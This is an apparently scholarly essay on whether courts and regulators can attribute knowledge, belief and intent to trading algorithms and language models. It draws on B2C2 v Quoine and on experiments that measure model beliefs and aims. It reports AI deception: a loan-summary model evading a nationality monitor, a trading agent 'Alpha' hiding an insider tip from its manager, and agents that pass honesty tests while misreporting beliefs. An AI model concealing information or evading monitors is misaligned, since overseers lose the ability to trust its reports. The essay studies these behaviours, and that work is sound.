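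On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and the number of orders on the market gradually fell. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated, from the few orders left, that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

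Quoine argued that the customers had traded by mistake, believing they would pay close to the market price. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party did not know but should have known, a court can still set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, but only if that party also acted unconscionably. Under either rule, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to consider what B2C2 knew about trades that no person on either side had seen.

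### The programmer's state of mind

Four of the five judges held that the contracts stood. The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic: it always produced the same output from the same input. Such a program does only what its programmer programmed it to do, so the majority worked backwards from its output to what Boonen knew. The trial judge had looked at what Boonen knew when he wrote the code. The majority also considered what he knew after that, up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, a programmer or operator could learn of a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and plead his earlier ignorance.

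Quoine did not need to show that Boonen foresaw this particular accident, only that he knew, or should have known, that nobody but a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and that he was acting to take advantage of this. But the evidence showed that he wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had reduced the fallback price from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The trial judge had found the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

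The majority also rejected Quoine's argument because, in their view, the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. That alone might have defeated the claim that the contracts were void, so the ruling on the programmer's knowledge mattered most to the claim in equity.

The design stance is enough to explain B2C2's offers. The rule "If there are too few orders, use a price of 10 bitcoin" predicts the disputed offers almost exactly. If we took the intentional stance and credited the program with a belief that the buyers were in trouble and a desire to exploit them, we would wrongly expect it to ask for more from a buyer who would pay more. The decision is therefore weak evidence against Sartor, whose argument concerns agents that people cannot predict from such a simple rule.

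### Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority had left out something essential, the state of the market when the trades were made. Under the majority's approach, Boonen would have had to foresee these very trades, or to know in advance that any trade at his price must be an error. When people make a contract in person, a court considers what was happening in the market at the time. Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", saw no reason to ignore this just because the parties had left the work to computers.

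Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He found the answer obvious, because B2C2 had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades in equity, where a court can refuse to cancel them if an innocent third party has since bought the coins. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards, and that the traders had chosen a way of contracting in which nobody could check the terms just before a trade was made.

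Mance's test seems better for obvious errors, because a court would not have to work out what anyone foresaw or find beliefs in a machine. It would also cover Sartor's gold ring example, since a reasonable buyer who saw the photograph would have known that the price was wrong. However, it would make trading somewhat less certain, because a trader who got a very good price could not be sure of keeping it.

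### Determinism and language models

The majority's rule applies to contracts made by deterministic algorithms, so it does not settle what a court should do about a language model. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

However, a program's determinism does not explain why its programmer's knowledge is relevant. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently. An operator can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word. The model is then close to deterministic, but no programmer has decided what it should tell a buyer about a collision. Conversely, if Boonen had written a program that chose at random between two fallback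 prices, the program would not have been deterministic, but his reasons for setting those prices would have been just as relevant.

As the court described it, B2C2's software could not develop its own responses. Boonen had chosen the fallback price and could explain why. The developer of a language model chooses the training data and methods, but nobody chose the sentence that the car buyer received. People often use such systems because they produce responses that nobody chose in advance. Laboratorium's *Complex Systems and Law* (2012), a contribution to the symposium on Chopra and White's book, observed that software is often valuable because it behaves in surprising ways.

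If a court applied the majority's rule to a language model anyway, it would often find that no human knew anything relevant. The model's principal could then keep the benefit of a bargain that a human agent could not have made honestly. The majority quoted the commentators Low and Mik, who warned against an approach to knowledge that would give everyone who trades by algorithm immunity from the law of mistake. The majority responded by looking to the programmer's knowledge, which avoids that immunity only if the programmer had some idea of what the program would do.

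Part of the rule carries over. The majority looked for knowledge of a type of mistake rather than its exact details, and counted knowledge acquired while the program was running. A developer whose tests show that a model takes advantage of confused buyers could therefore have the relevant knowledge, and so could an owner who reads the model's messages and lets it continue.

If neither of them knew, a court could adapt Mance's test and ask what a reasonable seller with the same file would have known. That may be enough to let the buyer undo the sale, since anyone who had read the repair bill would have known the denial was false. But it would not show that the model meant to mislead her. A rule that depends on the model's own purpose requires the evidence that Sartor took for granted, namely behaviour that repeating a stock phrase would not explain.

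## An experiment on whether beliefs predict what language models do

A stock phrase can explain one false sentence but cannot easily explain a pattern of answers and decisions that depend on the same fact. Someone who thinks a car has been in a collision will usually tell a friend, offer less for the car and decline a bet that it is undamaged. In September 2026 the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder published a test of whether language models show this kind of pattern. They asked each model many questions about one uncertain fact, used some of the answers to estimate how strongly the model believed it, and used that estimate to try to predict the rest.

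### Sixteen questions about one fact

The experiment covered three domains. For kidney disease, a model read a short profile of a patient from a US health survey, such as a 70-year-old man of normal weight without diabetes or high blood pressure, and judged whether the patient had it. For Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves among them, it read the transcript as one of the other players would have seen it and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. For social science, it read the materials of a survey experiment and judged whether people who saw one version would give a higher average answer than those who saw the other.

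Each domain had 500 cases, and Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from each model for every case. Three were estimates of likelihood: a number between 0 and 1, a choice among five numerical ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

One of these decisions came with no standard for making it, and the other 12 stated a standard in one of three wordings. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. Another offered a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. A third said that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that cares only about the average result should switch from no to yes at the same point in all three, because the expected gain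 and loss are equal at a probability of one third. Smolin and Wilder repeated this with standards of 20, 10 and 5 per cent. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

### From a degree of belief to a decision

Smolin and Wilder assigned each case a single hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. If z is 0.6 for a patient, the model acts as though the patient has a 60 per cent chance of being ill. An observer can't see z directly, so they estimate it from some of the model's answers and use the estimate to predict others.

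This would mean nothing if any rule could connect z to the answers. z can have as many digits as we like, so it could be a code in which the first digit gives the answer to the first question, the second digit the answer to the second, and so on. Such a code could fit a machine that answered at random, much as we can choose beliefs to fit the behaviour of Dennett's lectern. To call z a belief, we have to restrict how it can affect behaviour.

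The restrictions came from decision theory. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), including Wilder, worked out what must be true of an agent that acts at least roughly on its belief about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient is ill. The belief must contain all the information about the fact that the agent uses, so once we know the belief, we should learn nothing more from the agent's decision about whether the patient is ill. And as the belief gets stronger, the agent must become more likely to choose the action that suits that belief. Yamin and colleagues also assumed that the agent's preferences do not change from patient to patient. Otherwise we could explain any decision by saying that the agent happened to want it for that patient, whatever it believed.

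For decisions with a stated standard, Smolin and Wilder used this formula:

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

Here Pr(act) is the probability that the model says yes, and τ is the threshold that the prompt states or implies. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The number β measures how sharply the model responds to its belief, and α measures any general leaning towards yes or no.

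With illustrative values of α = 0, β = 2 and τ = 1/3, the threshold odds are 0.5. If z is 0.6, its odds are 1.5, three times the threshold odds. Because β is 2, we square that ratio and get odds of 9 to 1 in favour of acting, or a probability of 0.9. If z is 0.2, its odds are 0.25, half the threshold odds. Squaring one half gives odds of acting of 0.25, or a probability of 0.2. If z is exactly one third, the model is equally likely to say yes or no. A much larger β would describe a model that almost always follows the instructed threshold.

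A further assumption is that the probabilities the model reports equal z on average. Without it, z might rank patients correctly but could not be read as a probability.

### How well belief predicted behaviour

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated it from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They fitted the statistical model on some cases and tested it on others. They scored the predictions by concordance and R². Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the prediction accounts for, so always guessing the average scores 0.

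For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² about 60 to 90 per cent. Less capable models scored much lower, with scores broadly following general ability. The strong models switched from no to yes near a particular level of z. The weak ones also said yes more often as z rose, but only gradually and with a lot of noise. If anything, the scores for some weaker models are too high, because Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 answers were in a readable format. Llama 3.1 70B lost more than a third of its Werewolf cases this way.

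A regulator will often face a situation that nobody has tested, so it matters whether the predictions hold in new settings. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the wordings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the domains, then changed wording and domain together. For the most capable models, R² was still roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The predictions were worse when Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the likelihood answers alone and Werewolf was the new domain. For less capable models, accuracy fell much more when the setting changed.

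The wording affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. This effect almost disappeared in the strongest models. People are inconsistent in similar ways, and someone who dislikes risk has a reason to avoid bets, so the effect does not prove that the weaker models had no real beliefs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief that do not work exactly like probabilities.

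They also found that an observer may not need 16 questions. For the best models, a single answer giving a numerical probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

A reported probability can still be incomplete. Yamin and colleagues gave four models medical cases and compared the probabilities the models reported with the diagnoses they chose. In every combination of model and task, the choice contained some information about the patient's true condition that the reported probability left out. A doctor would show the same pattern if she regularly gave two patients a 30 per cent chance of illness but treated only the one who turned out to be ill. Taking the choice into account reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models.

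### Rival descriptions

By Dennett's standard, attributing beliefs to a system has to do better than describing it in other ways. Smolin and Wilder tried two more complicated descriptions. One let the probability of a yes rise with z along a flexible curve. The other used two hidden numbers for each case instead of one, because the models' answers might also depend on some further belief or disposition. Neither predicted noticeably better than a single degree of belief, so there was no reason to prefer them.

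But both of these alternatives still include something like a belief, and a tougher alternative would leave it out. For example, a statistician could use patients' age and blood pressure to predict which of them a model will screen, without mentioning what the model thinks. Such a formula might do very well for kidney disease, but it would be useless for Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder rely on this point when they argue that their method offers more than an ordinary trained predictor. This is a good argument that belief is useful as a general description, but weaker support for attributing a belief in one narrow task, where the statistician's formula might predict just as well.

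Smolin and Wilder also concede that a sceptic about interpretationism could accept every result and still say that z is only a score the network computes.

### Belief without aims

The experiment tested beliefs about yes-or-no facts, but not what the models wanted, because the prompts mostly told them what to aim for. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why this makes beliefs easier to infer. If we know any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. Smolin and Wilder specified how bad each mistake would be, saw the decision and inferred the belief. In the car sale, the regulator sees only the denial and has to work out both the belief and the desire.

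We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that we have no such list of desires for language models. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the final decision. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned to get around the monitor, or it might simply have acquired a habit of criticising some applicants more than others. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but we can't tell which explanation is right from the summaries alone.

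The kidney and Werewolf prompts also gave the models no obvious reason to hide what they believed. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. This is a serious limitation for rules on deception, because the regulator cannot treat "there have been no accidents" as the model's honest report when that is the statement in dispute. She would do better to look at decisions that depend on the collision but do not involve telling the buyer about it, such as the lowest price the model advises the owner to accept.

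### Which entity holds the belief

A regulator who finds a belief in this way still has to decide how much of it belongs to the trained model and how much to a single instance of that model. Smolin and Wilder tested this by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five separate times without being asked for a number. They then had the model continue from each piece of reasoning five separate times and give a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning, although probabilities that followed different reasoning still helped. The belief therefore comes partly from training and partly from what happens during a single conversation.

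Philosophers have proposed several other candidates. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) survey them in *Where is the Mind?* and reject the physical machine, because servers in different places may produce successive replies in the same conversation. They take three candidates seriously: the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of a conversation in which the model keeps the same persona, and a persona wherever it appears. They use "persona" to mean a stable set of values and traits, such as those of the helpful assistant that developers train models to be.

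Personas can change within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted from being an assistant to claiming to be conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they altered the stored internal record of its earlier replies but left the text unchanged, it called itself a language model every time. This suggests that a persona depends partly on internal states that carry over from one reply to the next. Their sample was small, and they describe the result as preliminary.

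If a persona is one mind wherever it appears, that mind can hold contradictory beliefs, because two users may tell it opposite things. Beckmann and Butlin think this is strange but not impossible. In law, this view would be a poor fit for knowledge of particular facts, since it would make little sense to say that the assistant knew about the collision while it was helping a stranger with a recipe. But a tendency to lie to buyers would show up in many conversations, so a regulator should look for it in the model or the persona. A rule could sensibly use the single conversation to decide what the system knew and the trained model to decide whether the developer must withdraw it.

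### Role-play and shifting beliefs

Smith and colleagues raise the further problem that a model's beliefs may change while we test them. They wanted clear examples of AI deception for testing lie detectors. Researchers often produce such examples by telling a model a fact, giving it a part to play and a motive to lie, and checking whether it contradicts the fact. In one case from MASK, a collection of honesty tests, the model plays a secret service agent concealing an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a scene in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. Gemini may not have been lying, just as a novelist isn't lying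 when writing a liar's dialogue.

In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, a request that almost always ended the roles in MASK. When they told it only to *pretend* to be Qwen, it readily stopped when asked. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, Gemini was making an honest mistake, although an observer who knew its usual answer would have called it a lie.

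Both problems could arise in the car sale. If the owner's instructions began by describing the model as the most persuasive salesman in town, the model might have made the denial because it thought the role required it. The buyer would be no better off, since she did not know the model was playing a role. But it would be harder to say that the model believed it was misleading a real person.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary role-play leaves a model's beliefs mostly intact. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical characters, such as Darwin, who held views we now know to be false. They measured belief with a probe, a simple statistical test that uses a network's internal activity to score how far the network represents a statement as true. On a scale where typical falsehoods score 0 and typical truths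 score 1, the training raised the score of the characters' mistaken views by only 0.05 in Llama 3.3 70B. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the model defended these views only 14 per cent of the time.

Other kinds of training had deeper effects. A more intensive method of instilling a character raised the score by about 0.12, and the model then defended the false views 62 per cent of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. After this training, the score for falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time. Someone who judged these models only by what they said would have missed most of the difference between a model playing a role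 and one whose beliefs had changed.

Probes have problems too. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may measure how plausible a statement sounds. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that what a model represents as factual can reverse within a few turns. At the start of a conversation about consciousness, the probe scored Gemma 3's denial of having experiences as factual, but by the end it scored the opposite answer as factual. Its scores for basic science hardly changed. When the model argued both sides in turn, the scores flipped with each change of role. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play rather than changing beliefs. If they are right, a probe's scores may sometimes depend on the role a model is playing, so the probe cannot serve as an independent lie detector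 unless someone has checked it in similar conversations.

A model's beliefs can also change when it isn't playing a role. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, look for changes in what a model says and in what it does with software tools after someone has tried to persuade it or it has only read material for a task. People also change their minds when they read, so such changes are not in themselves an objection to attributing beliefs to a model. But they mean that a test run last month, or in an empty conversation, may be weak evidence of what the model believed when it answered the buyer.

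### What a regulator may infer

Tests of this kind can give a regulator reasonable evidence of what a capable model knew about a particular fact. Unlike a court questioning a human witness, she can restart the conversation from just before the denial as many times as she likes, provided the developer has kept the conversation and the same version of the model. She can ask one copy for the probability that the car has been in a collision, another what price the owner should accept, and another whether to bet that a garage has a record of repairs. Because each question goes to a fresh copy, no answer can influence the next.

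If the decisions consistently fit a z close to 1, the model acted as though it knew about the collision. A z of 0.4 would look more like suspicion, the kind of belief that recklessness involves. Smolin and Wilder's method measures how high z is and how well it predicts the model's decisions, but lawmakers would have to choose the cut-offs. They would also have to decide what to do about models like the weaker ones in the experiment, whose behaviour fits no belief very well. An intent-based rule might never apply to such a model, however much harm it did.

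The regulator should be more careful when judging a single act. The experiment measured accuracy over many cases, and even a concordance of 0.9 means one pair of cases in ten is ranked in the wrong order. It also tested isolated decisions, whereas a sale may involve dozens of messages in which the model learns new facts and the buyer reacts.

Above all, she cannot infer from z why the model denied the collision. A model that knew about the repair bill might have wanted to mislead the buyer. It might also have been playing the salesman it was told to be, or have used the usual wording of an advertisement without connecting it to the bill. In all three cases, z could be close to 1.

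## Definitions that test for an aim in a system's behaviour

### Several aims can fit one act

A car salesman who knows about a collision and denies it may want the money from the sale, but he may also want to please his employer, end a tedious conversation, or leave a buyer he dislikes with a bad car. Each of these aims, combined with his belief about the collision, predicts the denial equally well. So measuring a language model's belief, as Smolin and Wilder did, does not reveal its aim, if it has one.

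Observing more denials does not help if the circumstances stay the same. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a measure that MacDermott and colleagues developed from Dennett's ideas. It scores how well an assumed set of preferences predicts what an agent does. Two sets of preferences that predict the same acts in every observed case would get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such methods work poorly when goals are coarse or underspecified.

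The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished a reason that merely makes sense of an act from the reason for which someone does it. A seller may need money and dislike the buyer, yet lie only for the money. On Davidson's account, the need for money is the seller's reason only if it causally explains the lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies the same standard to language models. To find out which aim produced an act, an observer has to change the circumstances so that each aim would be best served by a different act.

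### Ashton's four kinds of intent

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), the computer scientist Hal Ashton proposes definitions meant to suit any algorithm that learns its own behaviour. Direct intent has four conditions: the agent could have acted otherwise, it can observe or infer the result, it can foresee that its act might cause the result, and it aims at the result. The other kinds of intent build on this one. In the table, the agent is a program selling a used car.

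| Kind of intent | What Ashton requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The agent aims at a result that it foresees its act could cause | It denies the collision in order to sell the car |
| Means-end | The result is a necessary step towards something the agent directly intends | It gets the buyer to believe the car is undamaged, because otherwise she will not buy |
| Oblique | The agent does not aim at the result, but is almost certain that it will follow from the act or from the act's success | It knows that whoever buys the car will have to pay for a new axle |
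| Ulterior | The agent is already committed to acting later, in some foreseeable situation, with direct or oblique intent | Before any buyer has written, it is set to deny the collision to anyone who asks |

The words "or from the act's success" matter when a plan is unlikely to work. In Ashton's example, a man puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. If the bomb has a 10 per cent chance of exploding, planting it will probably not kill the passengers, but for Ashton it is enough that their deaths are almost certain if the plan succeeds. The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge seems too narrow for this case, because it requires the result to be practically certain to follow from the conduct.

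An algorithm with a fixed policy is committed in advance to everything it would do. Ashton feared that applying the concept of ulterior intent to such an algorithm might mean it is attempting a crime from the day of its release. That conclusion seems hasty, because the English statute on attempts also requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory".

Most earlier definitions of intent for machines drew on psychology or philosophy. Ashton started from law because a court is more likely to agree with a programmer about what an algorithm intended if the programmer followed legal precedent. Ashton also thought that computer scientists should not impose their own idea of intent on society. But English law offers little to copy. In 1985 Lord Bridge advised trial judges not to elaborate on the meaning of intent and to rely on the jury's good sense, so Ashton had to assemble the definitions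 from textbooks, scattered judgments and draft codes.

The aim was the hardest condition to define. Ashton first proposed that courts could infer an aim whenever the agent had an alternative that was less likely to cause the result, arguing that they already reason this way about a man who points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires. But direct intent requires only that the result be foreseeable, not that it be likely. A commuter who drives to work foresees a small risk of a crash and could have walked, so by this rule she directly intends to crash. Ashton later dropped the rule and proposed asking whether the agent would have done something else if its act could not have produced the result.

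### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been certain to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

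Ward and colleagues refine the simple test in two ways. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax. If only the tax reduction is guaranteed, she may still give for the other reasons, so the simple test would wrongly count the tax reduction as unintended. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee a set of outcomes together and look for the smallest set that would remove her reason to give. This excludes side effects such as the charity's unwanted newsletter. They also count an outcome as intended only in circumstances where the agent's choice makes a difference to it. If a spy signals submarines towards a minefield, and one misses the signal but goes there by chance, the spy does not intentionally cause its loss.

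In symbols, the central condition is:

E_π[Σ U] ≤ E_π̂[Σ U_{Y_π|W}]

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π̂ is another policy it could have followed. U stands for the things the agent values, and E for the total it expects on average. The left side of the inequality is the total the agent expects from π, and the right side is the total it would expect from π̂ if the outcomes in the set Y turned out, in the circumstances W, as they would have under π. If the right side is at least as large, those outcomes were the reason for choosing π over π̂. Y must include the outcome in question, W must include the actual circumstances, and neither may contain more than it needs. Both sides depend on the agent's beliefs about the world, whether or not those beliefs are true.

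Suppose a sales agent values a sale at 10 and a false statement at −1, and believes that the buyer will buy the car only if she thinks it is undamaged. Lying is worth 9, and telling the truth is worth 0. If the sale were guaranteed, telling the truth would be worth 10, so the agent lied to get the sale. Telling the truth would also be worth 10 if the buyer were guaranteed to think the car undamaged whatever the agent told her, so the agent also intended her false belief, as a means to the sale. If she were guaranteed to need a new axle, telling the truth would still be worth 0, so the agent did not intend her to need one. Ashton would say that the agent obliquely intended the axle bill, but Ward and colleagues' definition captures only direct intent. A rule that also covers knowing harm needs separate evidence of what the agent believed.

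Because an observer rarely knows what an agent values, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test that fixes the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent's policy changes. They prove that the test gives the same result as their main definition if the agent always does what is best for itself, however the environment changes, and switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

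Researchers applied the test to programs that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program had trained with coins in many places and changed course when the coin moved, so by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin.

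Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when he mentioned an apple. These were single conversations, and they are useful now mainly because one shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

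### A sales agent with nothing left to gain

The same problem would arise in an investigation. In an invented example, a regulator runs a sales agent 100 times from the point where a buyer asks about accidents, and the agent makes a false claim in 80 runs. She then adds a sentence saying that the buyer has signed a binding contract, so the sale is guaranteed. With that sentence added, the agent makes the false claim in 10 of 100 runs.

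A habit of writing that cars have had no accidents would produce the claim about equally often in both versions, so habit alone cannot explain the drop. If the extra sentence changed only whether the sale was at stake, at least 70 of the original 80 false claims depended on the sale, because only 10 runs with that sentence still contain the claim. Any one of the 80 therefore had at least a seven in eight chance of depending on the sale, which helps a court that has to judge a single denial.

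But the extra sentence may have changed something else. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), experimenters interrupted a model's reasoning about a grid task and added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was 95 per cent or more. A sentence about a contract is a weaker influence because it does not tell the agent what to do. The regulator should still add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about the buyer's choice of seat covers, and check that the rate stays near 80 per cent.

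The contract might also be a cue for a different learned response. Perhaps the agent trained on many conversations in which sellers reassure people who are still deciding and speak frankly to people who have bought. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching how the dog behaves when its owner is plainly sceptical, since a dog that persists is probably following a learned routine. The sales agent could be tested with a buyer who wants a damaged car for parts. If the agent wants the sale, it should now mention the collision, but if it has only learned to reassure undecided buyers, it should still deny it.

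The drop is also consistent with several aims. An agent that wanted to please the owner, reach a sales target or finish its task would no longer have a reason to lie once the sale was certain. The regulator may not need to choose among these aims, because all of them involve lying to get the sale. The difference between wanting to sell and wanting to mislead matters more. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which a user says that a correct answer will help him build a biological weapon and asks for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. Although it had a reason to answer wrongly, it hardly aimed to deceive him, since it told him what it was doing.

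The 10 false claims that remain may come from habit, from some other aim or from chance. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give an answer that it rates as less likely. Shkolnikov asked two models simple questions about records they had just read and compared the scores the models gave to the true and false answers. The models sometimes gave a false answer even when they had scored the true one higher. In the minority of cases where the selection method left a false answer possible, about one answer in five was false.

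### Later tests on language models

Shkolnikov also varied whether an answer could mislead anyone. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B each played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger. Alpha had to state in a report to a manager, Amy, whether it had received non-public information. Amy already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other. Concealing the tip brought no financial advantage in either version. The preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy did not know than when she did.

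This result is more direct evidence about deception than a drop in false sales claims, because the experiment changed what the listener knew and not what the speaker stood to gain. But the averages combine very different results. The difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when questions were framed positively, and only 8 and 1 when they were framed negatively. Because the aim nearly disappears when the question is rephrased, it is a poor guide to what a model will do next.

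Another result counts against the explanation that Alpha conceals the tip for profit. When concealment preserved the profits, telling Gemma that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns made it 12 points more inclined to conceal the tip. If Gemma had been pursuing profit, the effect should have reversed when concealment forfeited the profits, but the instruction still increased concealment by 3 points. Qwen showed the same pattern, with increases of 9 and 4 points. Perhaps an instruction about profit evokes the kind of character who hides things. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks suggested that the models had not reliably registered the payoffs.

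Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself, since the prompt or the training data may have supplied it. This is a sound warning against stories of machines that spontaneously turn against people, but intent doesn't require the objective to originate in the model. An employee who lies to meet a target set by his employer still means to deceive, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. The source of the objective matters more for deciding who should answer for the lie than for deciding whether it was intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of an algorithm, and counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the design.

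Asking a model why it lied cannot replace these tests. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text and the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own, yet the models later named one when asked. When the prompt had assigned a secret choice, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. Their explanations also followed whatever choice was already in the text. A model that explains why it denied a collision may therefore be producing a reason to fit the denial.

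Errors that lean consistently in one direction do not reveal an aim either. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) infers a hidden intention when a model makes such errors on ordinary reasoning questions, though it adds that this alone does not confirm deception. Shkolnikov objects that one kind of question may be harder for the model, and that nobody has shown what the model would gain by misleading the user.

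### Scoring a whole system

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a broader measure, the Functional Intentionality Test. The test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose (its behaviour serves a stable objective), foresight (it anticipates consequences), volition (it starts tasks nobody asked for), temporal commitment (it keeps to a plan despite interruptions) and coherence (its steps fit its ends). The average score places the system at one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. Under their proposal, systems at higher levels should get closer supervision or less freedom to act.

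Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet run the test on any system. They illustrate it with an imaginary program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, and give the program an average score of about 3.0, where the second-highest level begins. One point less on a single quality would lower the average to 2.8 and put it in the level below. They acknowledge that a system might behave differently when someone is evaluating it, and that they still need to show that different people would give the same scores.

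Averaging is a poor way to detect intent. A system with full marks on four qualities and none for foresight averages 3.2, which also falls in the second-highest level, although an agent without foresight has no intent in Ashton's sense. The score also describes a system in general, not the reason for any one act. A developer could lower the score by removing the sales agent's memory between conversations, but the agent might still lie to each new buyer to get the sale. The test may be useful as a guide to how much supervision a system needs.

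### Intent without planning

Some programs would score badly on foresight because they never predict anything. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A "model-free" program does this without building a model of the world, and once trained it looks up an action for each situation. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such a program can still act intentionally. "System 1" refers to fast, intuitive thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes from slow deliberation. People do many things intentionally out of habit, and ordinary legal accounts of intent do not mention planning. The philosopher Antony Duff, for example, requires only that someone wants a result, believes an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

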